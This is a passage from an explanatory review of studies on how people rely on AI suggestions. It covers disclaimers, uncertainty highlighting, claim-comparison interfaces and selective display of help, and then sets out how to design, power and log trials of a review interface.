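Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. In two of the eight datasets, people who chose from a list of answers picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time when the AI's top answer was wrong and another listed answer was right. They didn't know which answer the AI ranked highest, so they weren't simply deferring to it. The argument for the wrong answer may have been more convincing. Neither kind of help could search the web, so people had little new evidence for checking the arguments. Shi, Christ and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational,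 so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

### Uncertainty marks and disclaimers

A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" gives the user nothing to check, but it might prompt them to look harder. Highlighting doubtful words could show them where to look. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes to an AI's advice in an experiment with 400 people:

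- a disclaimer that asked people to verify the information
- red highlights on uncertain words
- an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer

Everyone answered two logic questions from a US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered, saw the advice and answered again. The table covers the logic questions where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

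| Advice | Good advice rejected | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 34% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 29% | 44% |
| Highlights | 48% | 38% |
| Implicit answer | 42% | 37% |

Highlights and implicit answers significantly reduced the share of bad advice that people followed. The disclaimer's effect was borderline (p = 0.05). None of them significantly changed how often people rejected good advice, although the increase with highlights was fairly large. Final accuracy on the logic questions didn't differ significantly between the groups.

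Bo and colleagues report that only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance. They base this on the share of good advice followed divided by the share of bad advice followed, a ratio that rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). But this ratio can be high even if people ignore nearly all the advice. Someone who follows 10% of good advice and 5% of bad advice has a ratio of 2, higher than any group's in the experiment.

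The disclaimer's advantage also didn't carry over to the jars, where no change to the advice significantly improved this ratio. The implicit answer left out the last step of the calculation, and many people apparently didn't bother to finish it. The share who moved their estimate towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when the advice was good, and from 85% to 57% when it was bad. This fits the theory of Vasconcelos and colleagues, because the extra work made all advice less attractive. Average errors again did not differ significantly between groups.

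Highlights may have worked poorly because they marked the wrong kind of uncertainty. A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes. The interface highlighted words with a probability below about 61%, using a stronger red below 37%. But a word can have a low probability just because other words would fit as well. A model might split the probability between "large" and "big" but assign nearly all of it to a wrong date. Participants weren't told how the highlighted words were chosen. Those who saw highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than did those who saw it unchanged.

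Highlighting claims that conflict with a source would give people something more useful to check. But it could also make them less careful with unhighlighted text, so designers should measure errors there too.

A smaller study, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), compared ways of displaying a disclaimer. In it, 52 people read short pieces of advice about finance, medicine and AI, with no disclaimer or with one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. They rated how much they trusted the advice, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them. They didn't have to act on the advice or find errors in it, so the study can't show whether disclaimers affected accuracy or reliance.

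The disclaimer's placement had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. They rated the bold disclaimer's influence at 3.40 out of 5 and the influence of a disclaimer they had never seen at 3.12, which suggests that the question didn't measure influence very well. The paper's subtitle claims that AI disclaimers "create overconfidence". The evidence for this is mainly a few written comments, such as one from a participant who found the AI more credible because it seemed aware of its limits.

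### Comparing two texts claim by claim

People who compare long chatbot answers have to find the differences before they can judge them. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface that does some of this work:

1. GPT-4 splits each answer into short claims that contain one piece of information each, using the original words where possible.
2. Another model scores how relevant each claim is to the user's question. Less relevant claims appear in lighter grey.
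3. The interface draws a line between similar claims in the two answers and labels it with a keyword. Pointing at a claim highlights the matching claim and the original text.

Suppose one answer is "Plant tomatoes in May and water them daily", and the other is "Plant tomatoes in March in a sunny spot." DxHF could link the claims about May and March under the keyword "planting time". The claim about watering would have no match, so the rater can see that the second answer doesn't mention watering. The rater still picks the better answer overall, and can hide the claims and read only the two texts.

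The researchers asked 160 people to choose the more helpful of two answers in ten comparisons, five with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. People made the right choice 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.03), but took an average of 18 seconds longer. Among people who were not completely certain of their answers, the gain was 6.4 percentage points.

A choice counted as "right" here if it matched a preference in an existing dataset from Anthropic, so a mismatch isn't necessarily an error. The result suggests that DxHF made people's choices more like those of other raters, perhaps because people using it overlooked less. It doesn't show whether each person's own choices became more consistent.

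Over 100 comparisons, DxHF would take 30 minutes longer and produce about five more choices that match the dataset. A company could use that time to get second opinions instead, but the study didn't compare the two. Some participants found DxHF distracting for simple questions, so it makes sense to hide the claims until the rater asks for them.

The paper also supports DxHF with a simulation, but this evidence is weaker. A language model scored 50 pairs of answers, either as whole texts or claim by claim, and a simulated rater preferred answer A to answer B with probability

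exp(β·s(A)) / (exp(β·s(A)) + exp(β·s(B))),

where s is an answer's score and β is how reliably the rater follows the scores. Scoring by claim helped most when β was low, which the researchers take as a sign that it helps unreliable raters.

The formula alone may have produced this result. The paper describes a split answer's score as the average of its claims' scores, but the printed formula adds them. Suppose two whole texts score 0.8 and 0.7. With β = 1, the simulated rater picks the better one 52% of the time. If each text is split into ten claims with the same average scores, the sums are 8 and 7, and the rater picks the better one 73% of the time with no new information. If the simulation used sums, the larger numbers could explain much of the apparent benefit of splitting.

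DxHF helps people see what two answers claim, but not whether the claims are true. A rater who doesn't know when to plant tomatoes will notice that the answers disagree but still have to guess which is right. Linking each claim to a source would address this, although nobody in these studies tested that combination. Shi, Cheng and colleagues also note that the interface isn't suited to judging tone, style or coherence. People need to read the whole answer to judge those.

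In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) suggests that language models could summarise long outputs and mark possible problems for raters. These marks would also be suggestions, so raters might over-rely on them too.

### Show the information only where it helps

Since the same help can improve some decisions and spoil others, an interface could show it selectively. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, trained a system to do this. From earlier answers, it estimates how likely people are to make a mistake on an item without help and with help. The value of showing the help is the difference:

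value = chance of a mistake without help − chance of a mistake with help.

If people misjudge a blurry photo 30% of the time on their own and 20% of the time with the AI's suggestion, the value is 0.10 and the interface should show the suggestion. If they misjudge an email 10% of the time on their own and 15% of the time with a suggestion, the value is −0.05 and the interface should hide the suggestion.

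Showing AI suggestions only where they are expected to help is different from showing them whenever the AI is unsure. When an item is hard for both people and the AI, a suggestion may not help. In existing data on spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without AI suggestions and 76% with them. Showing suggestions only where the system predicted they would help raised accuracy to about 81%. A rule based on the AI's uncertainty never did better than showing no suggestions.

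The researchers then tested the system with 545 new people, who classified either images or emails. Some could request help, up to a limit, while for others the system decided when to give it. On images, people were right 80% of the time when the system decided and 77% when they chose for themselves (p = 0.025). On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, not a significant difference. People followed unrequested advice on emails less often than advice they had asked for (85% vs. 96%), which may be why the system didn't help there.

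In both tasks, the help was a suggested label or a short list of possible labels, so the study doesn't show when to display sources or quotes. The method also requires human answers given with and without help, and a right answer for each item in the training data, so it doesn't suit matters of taste. For facts in a summary, a simpler option is to show short quotes by default and keep any verdict behind a button until the user has given a rating.

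## Test the interface with users and keep checking it in use

Suppose people at a company check AI-written summaries for mistakes. In the current interface, a second AI's verdict ("accurate" or "inaccurate") appears next to each sentence, and the reviewer accepts or changes it. In a new version, the reviewer reads quotes from the source document and judges the sentence before seeing the verdict. Some of the prompts, pauses and explanations described earlier also sounded like improvements but made no difference or did harm, so the company needs to test the new version before release and log its use afterwards.

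### List the likely biases and check that they occur

*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) adapts 12 questions about business decisions to paid labelling work. Each question covers one bias. The table applies seven of the questions to rating AI outputs.

| Bias | Question, in brief | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Could people fix on one reference point? | After several dull photos, a decent one gets a 5 |
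| Salience | Does something irrelevant stand out? | People favour the largest photo on the screen |
| Groupthink | Can people see what others thought? | An average user score pulls ratings towards it |
| Halo effect | Could irrelevant information affect the answer? | A fluent summary gets a high score for accuracy |
| Confirmation bias | Do people have preconceptions? | A reviewer who thinks bus use is falling doubts a correct figure |
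| Self-interest | Does anyone gain from a particular answer? | Pay per item rewards clicking "accept" |
| Sunk cost | Do people know how long the task takes? | Someone who expected 10 outputs and got 50 stops looking closely |

The other five concern liking an item, stereotypes, overconfidence, taking on a task without knowing the consequences, and doubts about pay. None of the 12 covers suggestions from a machine, so designers should add a question about whether people see an AI's answer before forming their own.

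When Draws and colleagues applied the checklist to 27 crowdsourcing papers, they could not rule out anchoring in 81% of them or salience bias in 93%. The checklist flags many possible biases, so the next step is to measure whether they occur. Boonprakong, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?*, relay the same advice from an earlier survey, that researchers should establish that a bias occurs before trying to reduce it because the remedy can backfire.

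Draws and colleagues tested a task in which crowd workers rated how strongly search results supported or opposed a topic such as zoos. In a pilot with 109 workers, agreement was only 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Workers' first ratings also correlated with the average of their later ones (0.31), which the researchers took as a sign of anchoring. They then removed ambiguous search results and recruited workers with better records. Agreement rose to 0.79 and the correlation fell to 0.04.

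Anchoring may not have caused the original correlation, though. The pilot covered two topics, and each worker rated results on only one. If the results on one topic were more favourable, workers on that topic would have given higher ratings throughout, even without anchoring. The second round had only 56 workers, so the fall in the correlation could also be due to chance (p is about 0.1). A cleaner test would randomly give half the workers a strongly favourable first item and half an unfavourable one, then compare their ratings of the same second item.

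Removing ambiguous items isn't an option in most rating loops either, because close comparisons become more common as the outputs improve.

### Pilot the wording and the defaults

Before a full trial, the company should watch a few intended users work with the interface and ask them what they think each label and number means. Reviewers might, for example, take "no quote found" to mean that a sentence is false, when the search has missed the right page.

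In *Using human factors methods to mitigate bias*, Militello, Diiulio and colleagues (2025) argue for this kind of early testing in medicine, based on their experience of building a decision tool for doctors. They argue that designers can find biases and misreadings before release, and that the way a tool communicates risk can influence bias in unexpected ways. This is a perspective paper rather than a trial, so it doesn't measure how many errors a pilot prevents.

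Defaults need the same attention. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* describes an alert that appears when a doctor prescribes opioids to a patient at high risk of an overdose. If the patient's record contains no order in the past year for naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, the alert recommends ordering it. If there is an order, the alert defaults to "Do Not Order" and prompts the doctor to check that the patient has the drug. A pilot can show whether hurried doctors accept that default without asking, which would send patients who never collected the naloxone home without it.

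### Compare the interface with the AI alone

The trial should include four conditions:

| Condition | What happens | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Reviewers have only the summary and the source document | Shows whether the AI's help is useful |
| AI alone | The AI's verdict stands | Shows whether human review is useful |
| Old interface | Reviewers see the verdict immediately | Shows what the company would gain by switching |
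| New interface | Reviewers see quotes, answer, then see the verdict | The design under test |

Researchers often leave out the AI alone, although it needs no participants. They only have to score the AI's verdicts on the same sentences.

Leaving out the AI's accuracy on its own can make a failure look like a success. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, discuss an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's help, a gain of 14 points, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In the same experiment, the human check was clearly worth having when the task was to classify pictures of birds. People alone were right 81% of the time, an AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

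Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 such results from 106 experiments. In October 2026, they published an update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Both papers express differences in units of standard deviation (Hedges' g), and a positive number means people with AI did better.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
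| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, then, people did better with AI than without it, but not as well as the better of the two working alone. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

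These averages don't predict what any particular interface will do, because the results varied enormously between experiments. There are also reasons to doubt the exact size of the loss:

- *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.
- Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update, from 54 experiments, include the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20.
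- AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves.

People in these experiments also had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 items, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. When people got explanations without feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better (+0.30), but that estimate rests on 24 results and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly varied feedback, so the difference could have other causes. Telling half of the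 reviewers the right answer after each sentence would be an easy way to test the effect of feedback in the summary tool.

Matters of taste have no accuracy to measure, but the result can still be compared with what the AI produces alone. For example, a photo program can make one automatic edit without any ratings, and users can be shown that edit and the result of ten rounds of rating, both without labels. If they choose the automatic edit as often as the other, the ten rounds have not produced an edit that users like better.

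### Use wrong suggestions at a realistic rate

To measure over-reliance, the company needs verdicts it knows are wrong. In a trial, it can use sentences experts have already checked. In daily work, it has to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the ordinary outputs.

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time in practice, about 10% of its verdicts in the trial should be wrong. In several of the experiments described earlier, half of the suggestions were wrong, which gives people far more reason to be suspicious. According to Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for product teams, rare mistakes may be harder to detect.

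The errors should also resemble those the AI actually makes. Beck and colleagues' annotators caught far more swapped digits than errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules, so a trial full of swapped digits would make any interface look good. The best source is a collection of the AI's past mistakes. With a pool of 50, each reviewer can get a different random sample of ten, so the result won't depend on a few unusually easy errors.

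The company should assign reviewers to interfaces at random and shuffle the sentences separately for each person. If everyone used the old interface first, an improvement with the new one could be due to practice.

In a rating loop, people who rate differently see different outputs from the second round on, so one interface may get higher ratings just because its users saw better pictures. Including the same few test pictures in everyone's session allows a fair comparison of the ratings. Comparing the final pictures without labelling them by interface shows which interface led to better ones.

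### Work out how many people the trial needs

Suppose reviewers accept 40% of wrong verdicts with the old interface, and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 30%. It uses the usual 5% significance level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of wrong verdicts that each group has to judge is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

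where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. This gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353.

That would be enough if each judgment came from a different person. But some people accept nearly everything and others check nearly everything, so ten judgments from one person provide less information than ten from different people. If each person judges m wrong verdicts and the correlation between judgments by the same person is ρ, the total must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The company then needs about 671 judgments per group, or 68 people.

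| Wrong verdicts per person | Sentences per person, if 10% of verdicts are wrong | People per group, correlation 0.1 | People per group, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 142 | 189 |
| 10 | 100 | 68 | 131 |
| 30 | 300 | 46 | 115 |

Longer sessions reduce the number of people needed, but with diminishing returns. Going from 100 to 300 sentences per person triples everyone's work and saves only 22 people per group at the lower correlation. The pilot can provide a rough estimate of the correlation.

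Smaller effects take many more participants to detect. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% would take 279 people per group, with ten wrong verdicts each. With 30 people per group, as in some of the experiments above, the trial could reliably detect only a fall of about 15 points or more. A non-significant result from groups that small is very weak evidence that there is no effect.

The analysis also has to allow for the correlation. Draws and colleagues recommend combining each worker's answers into one figure before running a statistical test. If the company instead treated all 680 judgments per group as independent, its chance of a false alarm would rise from 5% to about 15%.

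### Fix the main outcome in advance

A trial like this produces dozens of measures, including accuracy, time, satisfaction and trust. If the interface has no effect and the company tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level, the company still has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. Draws and colleagues therefore suggest setting thresholds before collecting data, and registering the plan publicly if the data are for research.

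The company might adopt the new interface if people accept significantly fewer wrong verdicts and final accuracy, at the AI's real error rate, is higher than with the old interface and with the AI alone. The second condition guards against an interface that just makes people reject more verdicts, whether right or wrong.

The trial would measure under-reliance less precisely than the number of judgments suggests. The 68 people would judge 90 right verdicts each, or 6,120 in total, but with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments by the same person, these are worth only about 618 independent judgments. The trial would have a 76% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of right verdicts that people reject.

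The plan should also say whose data the company will exclude, since dropping people who rush can favour an interface that encourages rushing.

### What a short online study misses

Even a well-designed trial with crowd workers can give the wrong answer about an interface that professionals will use all year.

In *AutoAnalysis*, crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. This is a correlation across studies with different tasks, but it is a good reason to test with the intended users. An interface can also stop helping as raters gain practice, as Jain and colleagues' evidence display did for fact-checkers.

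**Fatigue and habit.** A test of thirty items at 20 seconds each takes ten minutes, which is too short to show whether people will tire of a warning. Boonprakong and colleagues, who reviewed 127 papers on cognitive bias in human-computer interaction, cite research suggesting that debiasing may not last or carry over to other settings. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI tools in hospitals, criticizes a well-known model of why doctors adopt AI for leaving out how trust and over-reliance develop with repeated use.

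A crowd worker who misses an error might lose a small bonus, whereas a doctor who misses one might harm a patient. The doctor has more reason to check, but also has other patients waiting and colleagues interrupting. *Design and development of a machine-learning-driven opioid overdose risk prediction tool* reports significant difficulty fitting an already validated algorithm into clinics' records and routines.

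The company could therefore use an online study to rule out bad designs, then have its own reviewers use the best one for several weeks. It should analyse the first and last sessions separately, because averaging all the sessions would hide the effects of learning and boredom. It also needs to keep some reviewers on the old interface for comparison. The overdose alert's pilot has no comparison group, so if prescriptions change during the pilot, the alert will be only one possible reason.

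### What to log after release

For each item, the log should record the person's first answer (if the interface asks for one), the suggestion, the final answer, the time taken, and the versions of the model and interface. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer diagnosis, similarly recommends recording when a pathologist overrides the AI. An override can be right or wrong, so an expert also has to check a random sample of items.

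The company should keep seeding a few errors, correct them automatically after the reviewer answers, and leave them out of the training data. In a loop that collects opinions, the company can repeat some outputs to measure noise, as described earlier. The table shows how common problems would appear in the log.

| Problem | What changes in the log | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | People accept more seeded errors | The new seeded errors are harder to spot |
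| Under-reliance | People reject more suggestions that experts consider right | The instructions have changed |
| Anchoring on a displayed score | Ratings are closer to predictions when the score is visible | Little, if the system hides scores at random |
| Inconsistency | Repeated ratings differ more | The outputs are closer in quality, or the user has a new goal |
| Fatigue | Misses and noise increase late in a session and recover the next day | Harder items come later |
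| Habit | Time per item falls over weeks, and people miss more seeded errors | Skill, if they still catch the errors |
| Effect of a model update | Several measures jump on the same day for everyone | A new type of task started that day |

Time alone is a poor warning sign because both skilled and careless reviewers are fast. The overall acceptance rate isn't much better. In the following example, reviewers reject 4% of correct verdicts throughout, and any wrong verdict they change becomes correct.

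| | First month | Sixth month | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| All verdicts accepted | 89% | 92% | 95% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 30% | 55% | 70% |
| Time per sentence | 20 seconds | 9 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Final errors per 1,000 sentences | 66 | 91 | 73 |
| Errors per 1,000 with the AI alone | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Between the first and sixth months, the overall acceptance rate rises by only three points, but the number of errors reviewers remove per 1,000 sentences falls from 34 to nine. After the update, the reviewers add 23 errors that the AI alone wouldn't have made. The company might miss this problem because there are fewer final errors than in the sixth month. It would be better to have reviewers check only the sentences where the AI's confidence is low.

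The company would miss this if it kept using the old model's mistakes as seeded errors. A better model may make subtler mistakes, so the pool needs new examples after every update. Using old and new examples together for a month would show whether a change in results comes from the reviewers or from the errors.

Monthly figures can be noisy. If reviewers accept 15 of 50 seeded errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%, and the range is wider if a few people judged most of the errors. A small team may need to pool several months of data before reacting to anything but a large jump.

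Some problems, such as an AI's bias against one group of patients, appear only when the log is split by group. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* recommends monitoring subgroups, recording how often doctors accept or override alerts, and reviewing safety every month.

### How this compares with published guidance

Under Microsoft's framework, a product team starts by asking what mistakes the AI makes, how easy they are to spot, what harm they could do and which users are most likely to miss them. The team also imagines the news headline if users relied on a wrong output. That exercise is useful for choosing seeded errors, because reviewers most need to catch the mistakes that would make the news.

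The team then works towards three goals: users should understand what the system can and can't do, know when to check it, and be able to check it easily. The framework gives more guidance on design than the procedure above, but less on measurement. It recommends usability tests of accuracy, time and satisfaction, and warns that remedies can backfire, but it doesn't specify comparison groups, an error rate, a sample size or a log. For the first goal, the team mainly checks whether messages are clear and easy to find, but a user can understand a disclaimer and still accept a wrong answer.

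An earlier Microsoft report, *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, covers one of these gaps. It recommends comparing people who use AI with people alone and with the AI alone. It also gives an example of why a team can't just copy a design that worked elsewhere. Highlighting improbable words more than doubled people's accuracy when they researched cars with a chatbot, but a similar display brought programmers no significant benefit. Highlighting the code most likely to need editing did help them.

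In healthcare, Awad, Loveday and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Human Factors–Based Guideline*, first ask whether a decision tool is appropriate at all, which is worth asking before spending money on a trial. They evaluated the first part of their guideline by asking 30 workshop participants how useful it seemed, so we don't know whether following it reduces errors.

Microsoft's framework also covers only content based on a reliable source, such as a database or search results. It suits the summary tool but not a photo program, because there is no reliable source for which colours are best. For a photo program, designers would do better to start with the crowdsourcing checklist and rely on repeated ratings and unlabelled comparisons.
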